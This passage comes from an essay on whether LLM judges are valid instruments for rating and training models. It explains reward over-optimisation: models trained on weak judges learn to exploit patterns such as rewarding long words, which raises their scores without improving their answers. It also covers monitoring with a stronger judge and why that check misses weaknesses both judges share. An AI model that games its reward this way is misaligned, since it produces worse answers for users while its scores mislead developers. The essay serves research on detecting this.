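Before training, GPT-4o-mini had agreed with the majority of the three models on 83% of the medical criteria, but its typical mistakes included accepting an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the model trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked partway through training and then lost a quarter of its gains, while the model trained with GPT-OSS-120B kept improving.

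Some problems remained with the stronger judge. Judges who used the criteria preferred the trained model, but judges who rated overall quality without them preferred the original. The trained model's answers had become more complete but less accurate, relevant and concise. The criteria left out important parts of a good answer, a problem called construct underrepresentation, so even a judge that applied them perfectly would misjudge overall quality.

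The pattern also appears outside criteria lists. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that models trained with ordinary judges kept earning higher rewards from those judges but eventually earned lower ones from a better judge not used in training. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) lists such over-optimisation among the known weaknesses of learned rewards.

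### Why training is a harder test than selection

The imaginary essay machines show why a judge can be useful for choosing among answers but fail as a reward. Machine A makes random errors and machine B rewards long words, with the same error variance of 0.25. If all the quantities follow a normal distribution and a developer picks the highest-scored of several existing answers, each extra point of machine score brings an expected gain of

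$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(T)}{\mathrm{Var}(T) + 0.25} = \frac{1}{1.25} = 0.8$$

points of true quality with either machine. A best-of-N test would therefore rate them equally. Training would not treat them equally, because a model can't learn to produce machine A's random errors but can easily learn to use long words. With machine B, it could raise its score indefinitely without improving its answers.

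This may also explain why some researchers worry less about imperfect rewards. The subtitle of *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes training as "robust to erroneous rewards", which is plausible for errors that follow no pattern. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) reports that rejecting good answers tends to delay learning, whereas predictably accepting bad ones can stop progress or cause collapse.

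Students who adapt to an essay engine exploit the same kind of weakness as a model trained on automated scores, but they have fewer chances to find it. A test taker may sit an exam only once or twice and has to rely on rumours or a coaching school. A model in training gets a score for every answer, and the training procedure reinforces whatever raised the score, whether or not anyone knows what it was. Students also have other reasons to write well, while the score may be the only thing that shapes the model at this stage.

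Texas retrains its essay engine on fresh human scores during each test administration. Some AI researchers monitor training in a similar way. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses a stronger judge from another model family to rescore answers from the model being trained, on a separate set of questions, every 20 training steps. If the training judge's scores keep rising while the stronger judge's do not, the model is probably exploiting weaknesses in the training judge. The check can miss weaknesses that both judges share, and Zhou's results suggest that these are common.

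### Proposals for validity arguments

Several researchers now treat judges explicitly as measuring instruments and ask for evidence that would fit into a validity argument.

| Proposed evidence | Proposed by | Inference it mainly supports |
|---|---|---|
| Separate estimates of a judge's harshness, position bias and favouritism | Katoch and colleagues | Evaluation |
| Rates of wrong acceptance and rejection for each item on a checklist | Zhu | Evaluation |
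| Verdicts that change only when an edit changes the quality | Chen and colleagues (edited claims) | Explanation |
| A link between scores and what users do | Chen and colleagues (matchmaking) | Extrapolation |
| Ranking accuracy within prompts, and recovery | Landesberg | Utilization |

Landesberg separates four claims that developers tend to treat as one: that a judge's scores correlate with a reference, that they give unbiased averages for whole models, that they correctly rank answers to the same prompt, and that choices based on them are better. A judge can satisfy one without the others, so it might be good enough to rank models on a leaderboard but useless for picking an answer to show a user. This is Kane's principle that each use of a score needs its own support.

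None of these proposals evaluates a judge at every step, from the choice of tasks to the effects of decisions. The matchmaking study comes closest in one respect, because it connects a rubric to real outcomes and describes how the platform then revised its evaluation. But it describes its evidence as exploratory and does not address whether the judge scored accurately. Katoch and colleagues say that no one has yet systematically validated, at scale, what judge-based rankings measure.

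### Is this evidence too expensive?

The strongest practical objection is that judges change too quickly for such studies. *Dear Algo* (2026), which describes a search and recommendation system, says that validation applies to the whole instrument, including the model version, prompt, rubric, scale and threshold. A developer who changes any of these can't assume the old evidence still holds. Good checks also cost money. Mahmoud and colleagues had to consult three leading models about every criterion at every checkpoint, and note that cost is one reason developers keep using weak judges.

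They also found a warning sign that takes less computation. They had the model in training write answers when given the criteria, then measured how much less likely it was to write the same answers without them. When this gap stopped shrinking, the model had usually stopped improving. In four training runs, the measure's correlation with the three models' scores was between 0.91 and 0.97. It would need testing in other settings before anyone relied on it alone.

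Kane's rule is that bigger claims need more support, so a researcher who uses a judge only to decide which outputs to read first can skip most of this work, but a company that uses one to shape a model for millions of people can't. Much of the work also needs to be done only once, because questions with known answers, edited sentence pairs and their human labels can be reused with a new judge, and running it on them is fairly cheap. Evidence about the model's answers goes out of date faster. Developers need labels for a fresh sample after each major round of training, because the old labels describe answers that the model no longer gives.
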